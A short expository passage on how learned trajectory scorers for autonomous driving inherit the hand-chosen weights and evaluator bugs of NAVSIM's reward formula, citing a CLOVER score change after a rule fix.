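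Trajectory scorers and value networks both need a reward to learn from. For NAVSIM, people wrote the formula, chose the weights 5, 5 and 2, and decided what counts as drivable. A scorer trained on this formula learns those choices, along with any errors in the evaluator's code. When NAVSIM's developers corrected the rule that cancels penalties the human driver also incurred, CLOVER's extended score rose from 87.2 to 90.4.
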